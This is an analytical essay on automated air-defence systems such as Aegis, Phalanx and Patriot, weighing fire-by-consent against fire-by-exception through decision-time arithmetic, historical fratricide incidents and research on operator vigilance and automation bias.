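The bearings cover the direction of the coast, and three tracks now approach from there. The first is an anti-ship missile with the speed and height that the encyclopedia article *USS Jarrett* gives for an Iraqi missile in 1991. The second is an airliner that has just left a coastal airport, and the third is a friendly fighter returning low with a broken transponder.

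| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bearing 020 to 110 | Yes, 060 | Yes, 070 | Yes, 085 |
| Below 1,000 feet | Yes, 375 feet | No, 7,000 feet | Yes, 500 feet |
| Faster than 450 knots | Yes, 605 knots | No, 300 knots | Yes, 500 knots |
| Heading for the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No friendly or civilian reply | Yes | No, civilian reply | Yes |
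| Result in Auto-Special | Ship fires | Ship does not fire | Ship fires |

At 605 knots the missile covers about 311 metres a second, so it reaches the ship 80 seconds after crossing the 25-kilometre line. In Auto-Special, with the key at green, the ship launches within seconds. In Auto SM, the system prepares the same shot but waits for someone to press the fire button. If the whole team is busy with patrol boats, nobody presses it before the missile arrives. Classifying a track also takes up part of the 80 seconds. After interviewing air-defence experts, Calfee allowed his simulated officers up to 15 seconds to classify an aircraft if they were aggressive decision-makers and up to 30 if cautious.

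The airliner does not trigger the automatic rule, even though it is flying straight at the ship from a hostile coast, which might well alarm a tired officer. It fails three conditions, so it would not trigger the rule even if its transponder stopped working. Shortly after take-off it would have been below 1,000 feet, but flying much too slowly to meet the rule's speed condition.

The fighter meets every condition, and the ship fires at it. An officer judging this track individually might have remembered that a friendly patrol was due back from that direction, or called the pilot on the radio, but the rule has no condition for either. The captain could have prevented the shot by excluding the fighters' return route from the rule's bearings, or by using Auto SM in that sector, but would have had to anticipate the problem.

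Narrowing the rule to protect friendly aircraft also makes it miss some enemy weapons. An attack drone flying at 100 knots does not meet the speed condition, and a missile diving from high altitude does not meet the altitude condition. The ship would not fire at either automatically, so the crew would have to notice them and fire manually. If the captain lowered the speed limit to 90 knots to catch the drone, the rule would also cover friendly helicopters and light aircraft. A second statement for drones could use Auto SM, which requires a person's approval, where the conditions cannot separate friend from enemy. But more statements create more overlaps, which is why Galluch's crews tested how their packages worked together.

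### Judging in advance

In Auto-Special, people decide what the ship should fire missiles at when they write the doctrine statement and again when the captain activates it. After that, they can only intervene to stop a shot.

Setting the firing conditions in advance has advantages. Several experienced people can debate the wording for weeks with intelligence reports in front of them and test the result against real air traffic, whereas one officer might have half a minute to judge a track. The computer also applies the conditions the same way at any hour, while a frightened crew may misread a display. Scharre argues on these grounds that, under well-written doctrine, the system would not have fired at the Iranian airliner that the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) also thinks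 that better automation might have prevented the shootdown.

Their argument needs a qualification. If an airliner doesn't match a doctrine statement, the system won't fire at it automatically, but the crew can still fire by hand. To save the airliner, the crew would have to treat the lack of a match as evidence that the track was harmless, or let the computer block shots as well as fire them.

The main drawback of judging early is that the rule covers only what its writers thought of. According to CIMSEC, a website on naval affairs, American ships came under missile fire in the Red Sea in 2016 without having accounted for environmental data that affected the parameters of any engagement, although the Navy had developed tools to do so years earlier. The 25-kilometre limit in the invented statement depends on the radar detecting a low missile at that distance. If atmospheric conditions hid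 the missile until it was 12 kilometres away, the ship would have about 39 seconds instead of 80, and the captain might want a different rule.

Whether a decision made beforehand counts as human control is disputed. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, proposes that a weapon meets the standard of human judgment if its choice of target belongs to a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". He regards supervision of the later steps as optional. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that humans must have control at the point of use. They say an operator must understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and be able to question its choice instead of trusting it by default.

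An Aegis crew can understand how the system chooses targets because they wrote and tested the rules, but they have little time to question a particular choice because Auto-Special can fire within seconds. Work's standard also fits a doctrine statement less well than a guided bomb, because a captain who approves a statement has decided to attack whatever later meets a description, rather than a particular target as a pilot releasing a bomb has.

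The captain's decision to activate the rule partly answers this objection. A captain who activates saturation doctrine with missiles on the radar has judged that the rule's description fits the actual situation. But a captain who leaves the doctrine active overnight is relying on an earlier judgment about traffic that may have changed since. Galluch's habit of keeping doctrine off until he expected a fight therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the rules.

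### Phalanx

Some incoming missiles get past the outer defences. In Calfee's simulation, a cruiser fires two missiles at each target, and each missile has a 70 percent chance of hitting. If those chances are independent, 9 percent of targets survive the first pair. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a guide to a warship's defences during the 1991 Gulf War, shows layers that begin with missiles at 40 to 60 miles and end with a gun at one mile.

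That gun is Phalanx, a rapid-firing 20-millimetre cannon with its own radar and fire-control computer. According to a Navy fact file published on GulfLINK, a Defense Department website about the Gulf War, the system itself evaluates threats, tracks and fires at targets, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. It needs no instructions from Aegis, and the Navy also put it on ships without Aegis. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, taken from a Navy training manual, describes an automatic and a manual mode for use against aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, the gun fires at whatever its computer classifies as a threat, while in manual mode a person has to fire it.

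Manual mode leaves the operator very little time to approve fire. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, puts the gun's reaction time at about three seconds and says it opens fire at about 2,000 yards. A missile at 605 knots covers that distance in just under six seconds, so an operator who took three seconds to approve would use half the time available for shooting. A veto would come too late to prevent much, since the gun fires 50 rounds a second and a short burst is over before most people could react. The crew controls the gun mainly by deciding when to switch it from standby to automatic.

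An accident on 25 February 1991 shows what can go wrong with that decision. The battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait, accompanied by the American frigate USS Jarrett and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, when an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. One fell into the sea. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, flares and chaff (metallic strips that reflect radar) decoyed the other, which passed close behind Missouri before Gloucester shot it down.

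Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode. It locked on to chaff fired by Missouri and shot a burst, and four rounds hit the battleship two to three miles away. Nobody was hurt. *USS Jarrett* places the incident during the Silkworm attack, but *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, from the military news site TWZ, says the missile was out of range, so Jarrett did not fire during the attack, and that the burst came in a false alarm later that day.

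The timing matters when judging automatic mode. Jarrett's crew risked a mistaken shot in return for protection against a real missile if the burst came during the attack, but took the same risk with no missile in the air if it came during the false alarm. In both accounts, the gun fired at a decoy from another ship in its own formation, and its rounds carried well beyond its useful defensive range. Missouri's crew had also switched the battleship's four Phalanxes from standby to automatic during the Silkworm attack, and none of them fired, so the mode alone did not cause the accident.

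Phalanx accidents can also come from human error rather than the gun's own logic. In June 1996 a Japanese warship's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft, whose crew survived. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* attributes the accident to human error, though it was initially explained as a mechanical fault. The gun has since gained cameras that let operators look at a target before firing, if they have a few seconds to do so.

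A case from the Red Sea shows why navies accept these risks. On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, an Aegis ship, before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. CNN, citing US officials, reported that American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. A typical subsonic cruise missile covers a mile in about six seconds. CNN did not report the gun's mode, but with so little time left, automatic seems much more likely than manual.

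### The Navy's practice and the Army's

Aegis and Patriot can both fire by consent or by exception, so they differ mostly in how the Navy and Army use them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2002 Army manual under which a Patriot battery fought in automatic mode by default. An Aegis ship normally sails with no weapons doctrine active. Scharre writes that Aegis automation carries out the captain's intent, while Patriot automation carries out the intent of designers and testers whom the crew never met. He somewhat overstates the contrast, since Patriot crews could set zones, priorities and the override time, though not the values used to classify a track as hostile.

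The people in charge also differed in experience. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of one. Scharre writes that the person who "made the call" to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. Kahn and colleagues say that a user confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents, with Patriot in semi-automatic mode. Both accounts support the view that somebody approved the shot at the Tornado.

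Scharre bases his case that the Navy's approach is safer mainly on the Navy's record. Writing in 2018, he found no incident like the Vincennes shootdown in nearly thirty years, though Aegis ships had been continuously deployed around the world. Patriot batteries, by contrast, shot down two friendly aircraft within weeks of each other in 2003.

The Aegis record is good evidence that the Navy can avoid accidental launches in peacetime, but little evidence of how often Auto-Special would hit a friendly aircraft in airspace as crowded as Iraq's in 2003. More than sixty Patriot batteries operated there beneath 41,000 coalition flights, which produced millions of chances for a mistake. Aegis ships fired very few missiles in combat during the thirty years Scharre describes, and they mostly sailed with their weapons doctrine off. That period also begins just after the Vincennes killed 290 people.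 In December 2024, during heavy fighting in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18.

Navy training has not always encouraged caution either. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 manual that warned sailors their IFF equipment might be faulty, but also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Patriot crew following that instruction would also have fired at the Tornado.

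Navy practices might well have prevented Patriot's shootdown of the Tornado. An Aegis doctrine board tailors its rules to the expected enemy before each deployment, and nobody had done this with Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. It is less clear that Navy practices would have saved the F/A-18. A firing key does not protect against a false track if the officer turns it to green while automatic fire is active, but a crew that had activated the doctrine itself would have been less likely to forget that it was on.

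Hawley, whom Scharre interviewed, doubted that the Army could match the Navy's results. Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and see how well they perform, whereas deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. Army commanders are also judged by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages them from making the training harder. The Army could copy the written rules and the key fairly easily, but he thought it probably would not insist on the years of demanding practice that make them work.

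## How threat timelines push the choice

A commander can require approval for every shot only if the crew has time to give it. That time depends mostly on a few distances and speeds, so simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate.

### The decision window

Suppose a radar first detects a threat at range R0, flying straight at the defended site at speed v. The defender wants to hit it no closer than Rmin, because an interceptor needs some distance to steer and a missile that breaks up too close can still do damage. The threat takes (R0 − Rmin)/v seconds to reach that last acceptable point. An interceptor with speed u has to leave Rmin/u seconds earlier to meet it there. The system also needs a delay, t, to form a track, calculate the shot and get the missile out of the launcher, whoever makes the decision. The decision window, W, is what remains:

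W = (R0 − Rmin)/v − Rmin/u − t

In one example, a radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, and an interceptor flying at 900 metres per second must hit it no closer than 2 kilometres. The system adds a delay of 10 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers the 23 kilometres between those points in 76.7 seconds. Subtracting the system delay and the interceptor's 2.2-second flight leaves the crew about 64 seconds to decide. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the distance in 25.6 seconds, which leaves the crew 13. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the crew's decision time by almost four-fifths, because the system delay and the interceptor's flight time stay the same.

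These inputs are realistic, though the delay is the least certain. Boord and Hoffman use 10 seconds in a textbook chapter on missile defence, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air system. But *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT course presentation, allows 20 seconds to detect a launch and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. With a 40-second delay, the window is 34 seconds against the slower missile, and the faster one arrives before the system is ready. *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, lists a minimum distance of 1.5 kilometres for an American destroyer's short-range missile.

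Altitude matters as much as speed. Smith gives the destroyer's main radar a range of 167 kilometres, and detecting the 300-metre-per-second missile at that range would give the crew about nine minutes. But the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying near the surface until it is closer. In normal weather, the radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. A radar 15 metres above the water can therefore first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is 25 kilometres away. Smith compared 18 types of anti-ship missile against a ship of this kind and concluded that attackers should fly lower and faster.

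Commanders often want to fire the first interceptor early enough to leave time for a second if it misses. Suppose the crew needs five seconds to see the miss and launch again. Against the slower missile, the first interceptor has to launch about 10 seconds sooner, and the window shrinks from 64 seconds to 55. Against the faster one there is no window, because the first interceptor would have to launch a second before the system was ready. Under management by exception, the veto countdown has to fit inside the remaining window, so a longer countdown can leave the battery no time for a second shot. The battery could fire two interceptors together instead, but it would use up its stock faster.

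### Ten tracks at once

The formula covers one threat and one decision. Suppose ten tracks cross the 25-kilometre line together at 300 metres per second, and a single operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the longest Calfee allowed an aggressive officer in his simulated cruiser. In 64 seconds the operator can judge only four. The other six go unengaged under management by consent, whereas under management by exception the battery fires at all six without anyone having reviewed them.

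Fifteen seconds is also fairly quick. Bertuccelli allowed 10 to 60 seconds for a Patriot crew to verify and identify a target, and at 60 seconds each, the operator would review only one of the ten.

The operator can at least choose which four tracks to look at, and the best choice depends on the mode. Under consent, the operator should start with the tracks most likely to be missiles, since the system won't fire at any of them without approval. Under exception, the operator should look for the tracks most likely to be friendly. Patriot ranks its queue by threat, which helps more with finding missiles than with finding friendly tracks.

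Automatic fire is still limited by how fast the battery can launch. Weapons usually leave the launcher one at a time, and in Boord and Hoffman's example a second missile follows five seconds after the first. Ten launches would then take 45 seconds, which fits inside the 64-second window. Against ten missiles at 900 metres per second, the battery would get off only three shots in 13 seconds, and seven missiles would get through even in automatic mode. A battery with more launchers would do better, but automatic fire would still help most against raids that are too large for the crew to handle and small enough for the launchers.

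Firing quickly also leaves the operator less time to veto. If the computer fires at the first of the ten tracks immediately and at another every five seconds, the operator can finish reviewing at most three tracks before the missiles assigned to them launch. Once an interceptor has launched, the operator can stop the engagement only by aborting it in flight.

Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but accepts the case for near-autonomous operation against large numbers of ballistic missiles. He writes that operators could be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot, or if they trusted the automation too little and kept interfering with it. Work likewise traces the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis to raids too big for human operators to handle.

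### What each default costs

Either default can be wrong when no decision comes in time. Let p be the chance that an unreviewed track is hostile, CF the cost of killing a friendly aircraft and CL the cost of a leaker, a hostile missile or aircraft that gets through. Firing costs (1 − p) × CF on average, and holding fire costs p × CL. Exception is therefore the cheaper default when

p > CF/(CF + CL)

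If a leaker is ten times as bad as a friendly kill, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 percent. If a friendly kill is ten times as bad as a leaker, it is about 91 percent.

If each of the six unreviewed tracks has a 90 percent chance of being hostile, consent lets through 5.4 missiles on average, while exception kills 0.6 friendly aircraft. If a missile getting through counts as ten times as bad as killing a friendly aircraft, the expected harm is 90 times as great under consent.

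This is an illustration and no army's actual policy. It assumes that every track is either friendly or hostile, that every shot hits, that firing a missile carries no penalty and that operators judge equally well in both modes. Assuming that every shot hits makes little difference. If interceptors hit friend and foe alike 70 percent of the time, both sides of the comparison shrink by the same proportion and the threshold does not change. But if firing a missile is half as bad as losing a friendly aircraft, perhaps because the battery is running out of missiles, the 9 percent threshold rises to about 14 percent.

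How heavily to weigh each error is harder to settle. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) suggests giving very heavy weight to mistaking a civilian for a target. The loss of an airliner with 290 people aboard could easily outweigh a hit on a warship, which would put the threshold above 50 percent. Bertuccelli made nearly the opposite comparison for Patriot, where failing to launch could kill thousands and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. At 1,000 deaths against ten, the threshold is about 1 percent, so the battery should fire at a track that is 98 percent likely to be friendly. That rule might be defensible if the missile could be carrying nerve gas into a city, but it would be terrible for an ordinary day of the 2003 war.

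The crew also needs to know p, which it mostly infers from the computer's label. Suppose 10,000 tracks pass a battery, of which 10 are hostile missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. The computer labels all ten missiles hostile, but also 1 percent of the aircraft, about 100 of them. Only 10 of the 110 tracks labelled hostile are missiles, so p is about 9 percent, right at the threshold. A commander who had heard that the computer was 99 percent accurate might put p at 99 percent and choose management by exception. If the computer mislabelled 2 percent of the aircraft, p would be about 5 percent and consent would be the better default.

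At this break-even point, the battery would shoot down 100 friendly aircraft to stop ten missiles. I doubt any air force would call that an even trade, so a ratio of harms that seems reasonable for one shot can be badly wrong for a whole campaign.

Misclassification can distort the other inputs too. When Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile in 2003, the error made the track look almost certainly hostile. It also made holding fire seem more dangerous and led the crew to think they had a deadline, although the aircraft was flying home and posed no threat.

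### From mortar rounds to drone swarms

The table applies the window formula to several kinds of threat, using the same interceptor, delay and minimum distance as before. The detection ranges and speeds are rough, and real systems differ a good deal.

| Threat | First detected at | Speed | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 10 km | 42 m/s | About 180 s |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 300 m/s | 64 s |
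| Ballistic missile | 100 km | 1,500 m/s | 53 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 900 m/s | 13 s |
| Low-flying hypersonic missile | 25 km | 2,400 m/s | None |

A ballistic missile may fly for several minutes, but a battery's own radar covers only part of the flight. Bertuccelli gives flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for its Al Samoud. Herrera and Foltynova, in *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*, put Patriot's radar range at 100 kilometres, the figure in the table. If the battery had to stop the missile at least 10 kilometres away, the window would fall to 39 seconds. In *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, a US military news article by White, a Patriot officer says operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide.

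A window of that length may be enough for an operator in the shelter but not for a distant headquarters. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own specific approval for each engagement. Hawley thought that ballistic missiles often left too little time to get this approval, and that the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the order was never tested. Crews had faced the same shortage of time against Scuds in 1991, when they switched to automatic mode.

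Mortar rounds leave even less time. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 45 degrees at a target 3 kilometres away is in the air for about 25 seconds. A defence with a 10-second delay has at most 15 seconds for a human decision and the flight of its own shells. But few friendly aircraft fly like a mortar round, so p is probably high and management by exception is easier to justify than against cruise missiles.

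The Fandom wiki article *Sea skimming* gives a warning time of 25 to 60 seconds for sea-skimming missiles that appear over a horizon 28 to 46 kilometres away. Those figures fit only supersonic missiles, since a subsonic missile flying at 300 metres per second would take 93 seconds to cover even the shorter distance. *Aerial targets*, from QinetiQ, a company that makes practice targets, says crews have less than a minute against missiles flying at two to four times the speed of sound.

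Even a subsonic missile can leave a crew too little time to respond if they are slow to recognize it. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark. According to Station HYPO, a naval history website, the first left the aircraft about 42 kilometres away, two minutes before it hit. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. With a minute left, the tactical action officer had the ship's Phalanx gun put on standby, and when the lookout reported an incoming missile, nobody passed the report to that officer. The crew had over a minute and a half to decide in theory but almost none in practice, because they needed a usable track before they could decide. With Phalanx on standby, the default was also not to fire.

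The hypersonic case is the most extreme. Isegoria, a blog, quotes the Navy as saying that its ships have several minutes to respond to a hypersonic weapon on a ballistic path, but as little as 10 seconds once a low-flying one crosses the radar horizon. At seven times the speed of sound, the missile in the table covers 25 kilometres in just over 10 seconds. The window formula gives minus 3 seconds, so the last useful moment to fire passes before the system is ready. Automatic mode cannot help, because the system would be ready too late even if the operator took no time.

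Drones put pressure on crews mainly through numbers. Russia's military said it shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in the night before 16 November 2026, a record at the time, according to ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), from Owl Insight, a newsletter that compiles official figures, puts the Russian count at 1,441 the next night. Russia launched 6,421 drones at Ukraine that month, with a peak of 707 in one night. Outsiders can't confirm most of these figures, which come from the two militaries themselves.

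The choice of mode depends less on these totals than on how many drones reach one place together. At 15 seconds per track, one person could judge 1,336 drones in about five and a half hours if they arrived one after another at the same battery, but they arrive in bunches at many places. If 40 reached a refinery together, each allowing the three minutes shown in the table, one operator could review 12 and four could review them all. So even a fairly large drone attack doesn't necessarily rule out consent.

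The damage a leaker can do also matters. ABC News puts the Ukrainian drones' payload at about 50 kilograms. One that hits an empty field is a far smaller loss than a friendly aircraft, but if defenders judged the two losses equal at some site, the threshold would be 50 percent instead of 9. For a refinery that one drone can set on fire, the lower figure might be closer. An analyst quoted by ABC News estimated that about 10 percent of drones typically get through, and the Ukrainian figures imply about 18 percent for November. Neither source reports which engagement modes the crews used, so these leak rates aren't evidence against consent.

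Mixed raids make the choice much harder. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026) reports that on 7 November Russia sent 172 drones, 137 of them jet-powered, together with ballistic missiles and Zircon hypersonic missiles. A crew might have minutes to judge a propeller drone but only seconds to judge a missile arriving behind it. If one engagement mode covers the whole raid, the commander must either let the system fire on the drone unless vetoed, even though the crew has time to approve the shot, or require approval to fire on the missile, when there may be no time to give it.

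### Buying time for consent

Short windows partly result from what defenders have bought, so one objection to handing the decision to the computer is that they should detect threats earlier or employ more operators instead. With several operators working in parallel, consent can cover a whole raid if the window is long enough for each person to judge all their tracks in turn. Three operators could therefore handle the ten tracks at 300 metres per second, because each would have at most four tracks, or 60 seconds of work, in a 64-second window.

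Three people is a reasonable number. Work argues that requiring human approval of every step can take an impossible number of operators, such as 40 for a bomb that releases 40 small guided weapons. That argument is convincing for weapons that strike within seconds of release, but much less so for a battery facing subsonic missiles, where each operator has time to handle several tracks. The extra operators would still need consoles, training and a way to avoid approving two shots at the same target.

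Earlier detection also helps, but least against the fastest threats. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 3.3 seconds against a missile flying at 300 metres per second, 1.1 seconds at 900 and 0.4 at 2,400. For one operator to review all ten tracks, the radar would have to detect them 51 kilometres away if they fly at 300 metres per second and 148 kilometres away if they fly at 900.

A stronger radar on the same mast wouldn't detect a sea-skimming missile much earlier, because the missile stays below the horizon until it is close. Boord and Hoffman note that doubling the distance to the horizon requires mounting the radar about four times as high. Moving the sensor off the mast works better. A Navy-funded research proposal listed by Inknowvation, a database of small-business awards, estimates that an airborne radar could detect a low hypersonic missile 50 to 60 seconds before impact,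 compared with as little as 10 seconds for the ship's own radar. For the missile in the table, an operator who would otherwise have no time to decide would have 37 to 47 seconds, enough to judge two or three tracks. This is good evidence for the objection, although it is a developer's estimate and the ship would also need an interceptor able to hit such a missile.

The US military is trying to gain this time. DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to prototype ‘unique’ optical sensor* describes a sensor for early warning of hypersonic cruise missiles, and the Navy funded a network of sensors on buoys under *Buoy Based Distant Early Warning for Hypersonics* (2025). In August 2026 the Missile Defense Agency invited interest in a mobile radar for tracking hypersonic missiles, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. CSIS's *Patriot* also describes an upgrade that extends the Patriot radar's range by 30 percent,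 which would lengthen the ballistic missile window in the table from 53 seconds to 73. A newer command network lets a battery fire using other sensors' data, and the Army used it to intercept two cruise missiles in a 2019 test.

But remote sensors only help a battery that can communicate with them, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment. Commanders may also prefer to use the extra seconds for a second shot. Attackers can also respond by flying lower and faster or by sending more missiles.

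Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend management by consent because it keeps the operator involved, except when the available time is close to zero. They don't say how close, but the practical limit seems to be the time a competent operator needs to judge one track. Adding operators can make consent work even in a large raid, but only if the available time is longer than that. Ten operators who each need 15 seconds to judge a track would all miss a 13-second window.

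A veto also fails when the operator has too little time to judge the threat. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks whether a human really controls a weapon if there is very little time to override it. An operator who has 13 seconds but needs 15 to make a judgment could only guess whether to approve or stop the engagement. When a missile leaves so little time, the commander who sets the mode has largely decided whether the battery will fire, possibly hours before the track appears.

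## What firing unless vetoed does to the operator

Under management by exception, the operator's main job is to stop wrong shots. To stop one, the operator has to notice that a shot is coming, suspect that it is wrong, find evidence, decide, and press stop before the veto window closes. The weapon fires if any of these steps fails.

Suppose track 41 is the friendly jet with the broken transponder, and the battery counts down ten seconds before it fires. An alert operator might notice the countdown after one second, take two more to sense that something is wrong, spend four checking the safe corridors, and need one second to decide and one to press the button. That takes nine seconds, just under the limit. If the operator were reading another screen and noticed the countdown three seconds later, the missile would launch two seconds before the operator pressed stop.

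An operator who manages each of the five steps nine times out of ten will stop only 59 percent of wrong shots, if the steps are independent. At eight times out of ten, the figure falls to 33 percent. Both figures are rough, since a tired operator is probably worse at several steps at once.

### Noticing the shot

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, wrote an email about the previous year's Patriot shootdowns. Hawley recounts that Vane asked how to establish vigilance at the right time in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

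Vane was hardly exaggerating. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* and report that operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time. People lose vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events, much sooner than that. The 2005 primer by Hawley and colleagues cites a 1982 book by Davies and Parasuraman for the finding that even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

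In many laboratory tests of vigilance, the rare event occurs several times, whereas a Patriot operator might meet one wrong shot in a whole career. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to the operator's situation by making the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group did a simple watching task, another monitored a simulated aircraft's engines while steering and managing the fuel, and a third monitored only the engines. In the first two groups, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The third group caught it equally well in both periods.

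The third group's result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a person with no other tasks can monitor a complex display for at least half an hour. But Patriot operators usually do have other tasks. In "double-hatting", one operator manages the system's settings and controls its fire at the same time. The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed tended to see this as an inevitable part of the job.

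Psychologists have disagreed about why people get worse at monitoring. One theory is that the work is so dull that they stop trying. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this with two monitoring tasks, one designed by earlier researchers to encourage mindless responding, and measured mental workload and stress with questionnaires. People found both tasks demanding, so the decline looks more like exhaustion than a lack of effort. If so, ordering a crew to pay more attention would do little good. Making operators keep a log is a common remedy, but Hawley and colleagues point out that people can write the entries without thinking about them.

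Computers now detect most targets, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, argues that problems with human vigilance return when the automated system malfunctions or something unusual happens. In a battery, the computer's error is the rare event, and the operator has to detect it without the computer's help.

Noticing is probably the easiest of the five steps to support, because a battery can sound an alarm whenever a shot is due. The alarm only helps if operators pay attention to it. Drzymala and colleagues say that turning off or ignoring alerts may be a sign that an operator does not understand the system's modes.

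### Suspecting a system that is usually right

Vane also complained of an "absolute trust in automation", according to Hawley's 2007 review, and this explains the 2003 shootdowns better than boredom does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had seen a hostile symbol heading for the battery, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case was already preparing for an engagement. They had noticed the tracks but did not suspect that the system was wrong.

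Operators can come to trust a system this much simply by using it. Suppose a computer announces 1,000 shots over several years of exercises, and one of them is wrong. A very good operator, who always doubts the wrong shot and doubts only 1 percent of the right ones, will still doubt about 11 shots, and 10 of them will turn out to be fine. After a few of these false alarms, the operator will probably take the next doubt less seriously, even if that shot is the wrong one.

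A more reliable computer makes this worse because operators have even less reason to check it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense*, cite research by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman for the claim that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. They also describe a "Catch-22" of supervisory control, in which designers bring in automation because they think it does the job better than people, then rely on people to catch its mistakes.

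A more reliable system also makes fewer mistakes, so it can still be safer. If a computer plans 10 wrong shots and the crew stops half of them, 5 get through. If a better computer plans 2 and a more trusting crew stops none, only 2 get through. But in the second case the veto prevents no wrong shots, and a commander who counts on it as a safeguard is mistaken.

The Army changed its training after 2003. According to Hawley, it accepted that the system is not always right, and trainees now learn to query the system about its classifications. The new training seems to have had some effect. Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Automation bias, which means accepting the system's recommendation without critical thought, averaged only 3.0. Most soldiers thought their training had made them too aware of the consequences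 to fire just because the system recommended it.

The low score could also be a bad sign. Warrant officers who specialized in the system worried more about automation bias than others did, although the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. The soldiers gave their highest average score, 6.9, to an incomplete understanding of how the system works. Operators who do not know when a computer tends to make mistakes will find it hard to suspect a mistake, even if their instructors often warn them against blind trust.

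### Getting back into the battle

To check a suspicion that a shot is wrong, an operator needs to know where friendly aircraft are, what headquarters can see and which mode the battery is in. An operator who has been running the battle by hand already knows most of this, but one who has been watching a computer run it may have to work it out from scratch. Hawley explains that Vane's "one minute of panic" was the crew rushing to piece this information back together.

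Hawley's 1992 warning, which he wrote up as an unpublished paper on automation in air defence, covered this problem. The paper became the basis of the 2005 primer, but he and his colleagues revised it after the shootdowns, so the primer is weak evidence of what he predicted beforehand. A better record is Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, which reports work from 1992 and 1993. It warns that operators who hand tasks to an automatic controller may be slow to detect an abnormal situation, may take too long to decide what to do, and may lose the skills they need to carry out the right steps in time. The loss of skill affects even an operator who has made the correct decision and only has to stop the shot.

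The 1994 report describes the general weakness well, but not a false track or an order that accidentally launched a missile. So a warrant officer who had helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns was too generous in later telling Hawley that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley claims only that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing.

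The warning also lacked measurements from air defence. Hawley had been building a simulator in which soldiers would have supervised an automated air battle, but the contract ended for lack of funds before any experiments took place. The 2005 primer by Hawley and colleagues cites a 1984 government report on factory automation to support the claim that people are slow to return to the loop. Factories are very different from missile batteries, so the finding supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

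Even a short delay matters if the whole decision takes seconds. Hawley writes that the crew in the Tornado case had less than 10 seconds to decide, but the British board of inquiry put the time at about a minute. They may have started counting from different moments. An operator could call another unit in a minute, but in ten seconds could do little more than reread the screen, which shows the same conclusion the operator needs to check.

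Operators can also look for evidence in the wrong place. Drzymala and colleagues describe "attentional tunneling", in which an operator spends so long trying to make sense of one piece of information that they leave other tasks undone. A crew also won't ask another unit about a track if it doesn't know that the unit has a better view of it.

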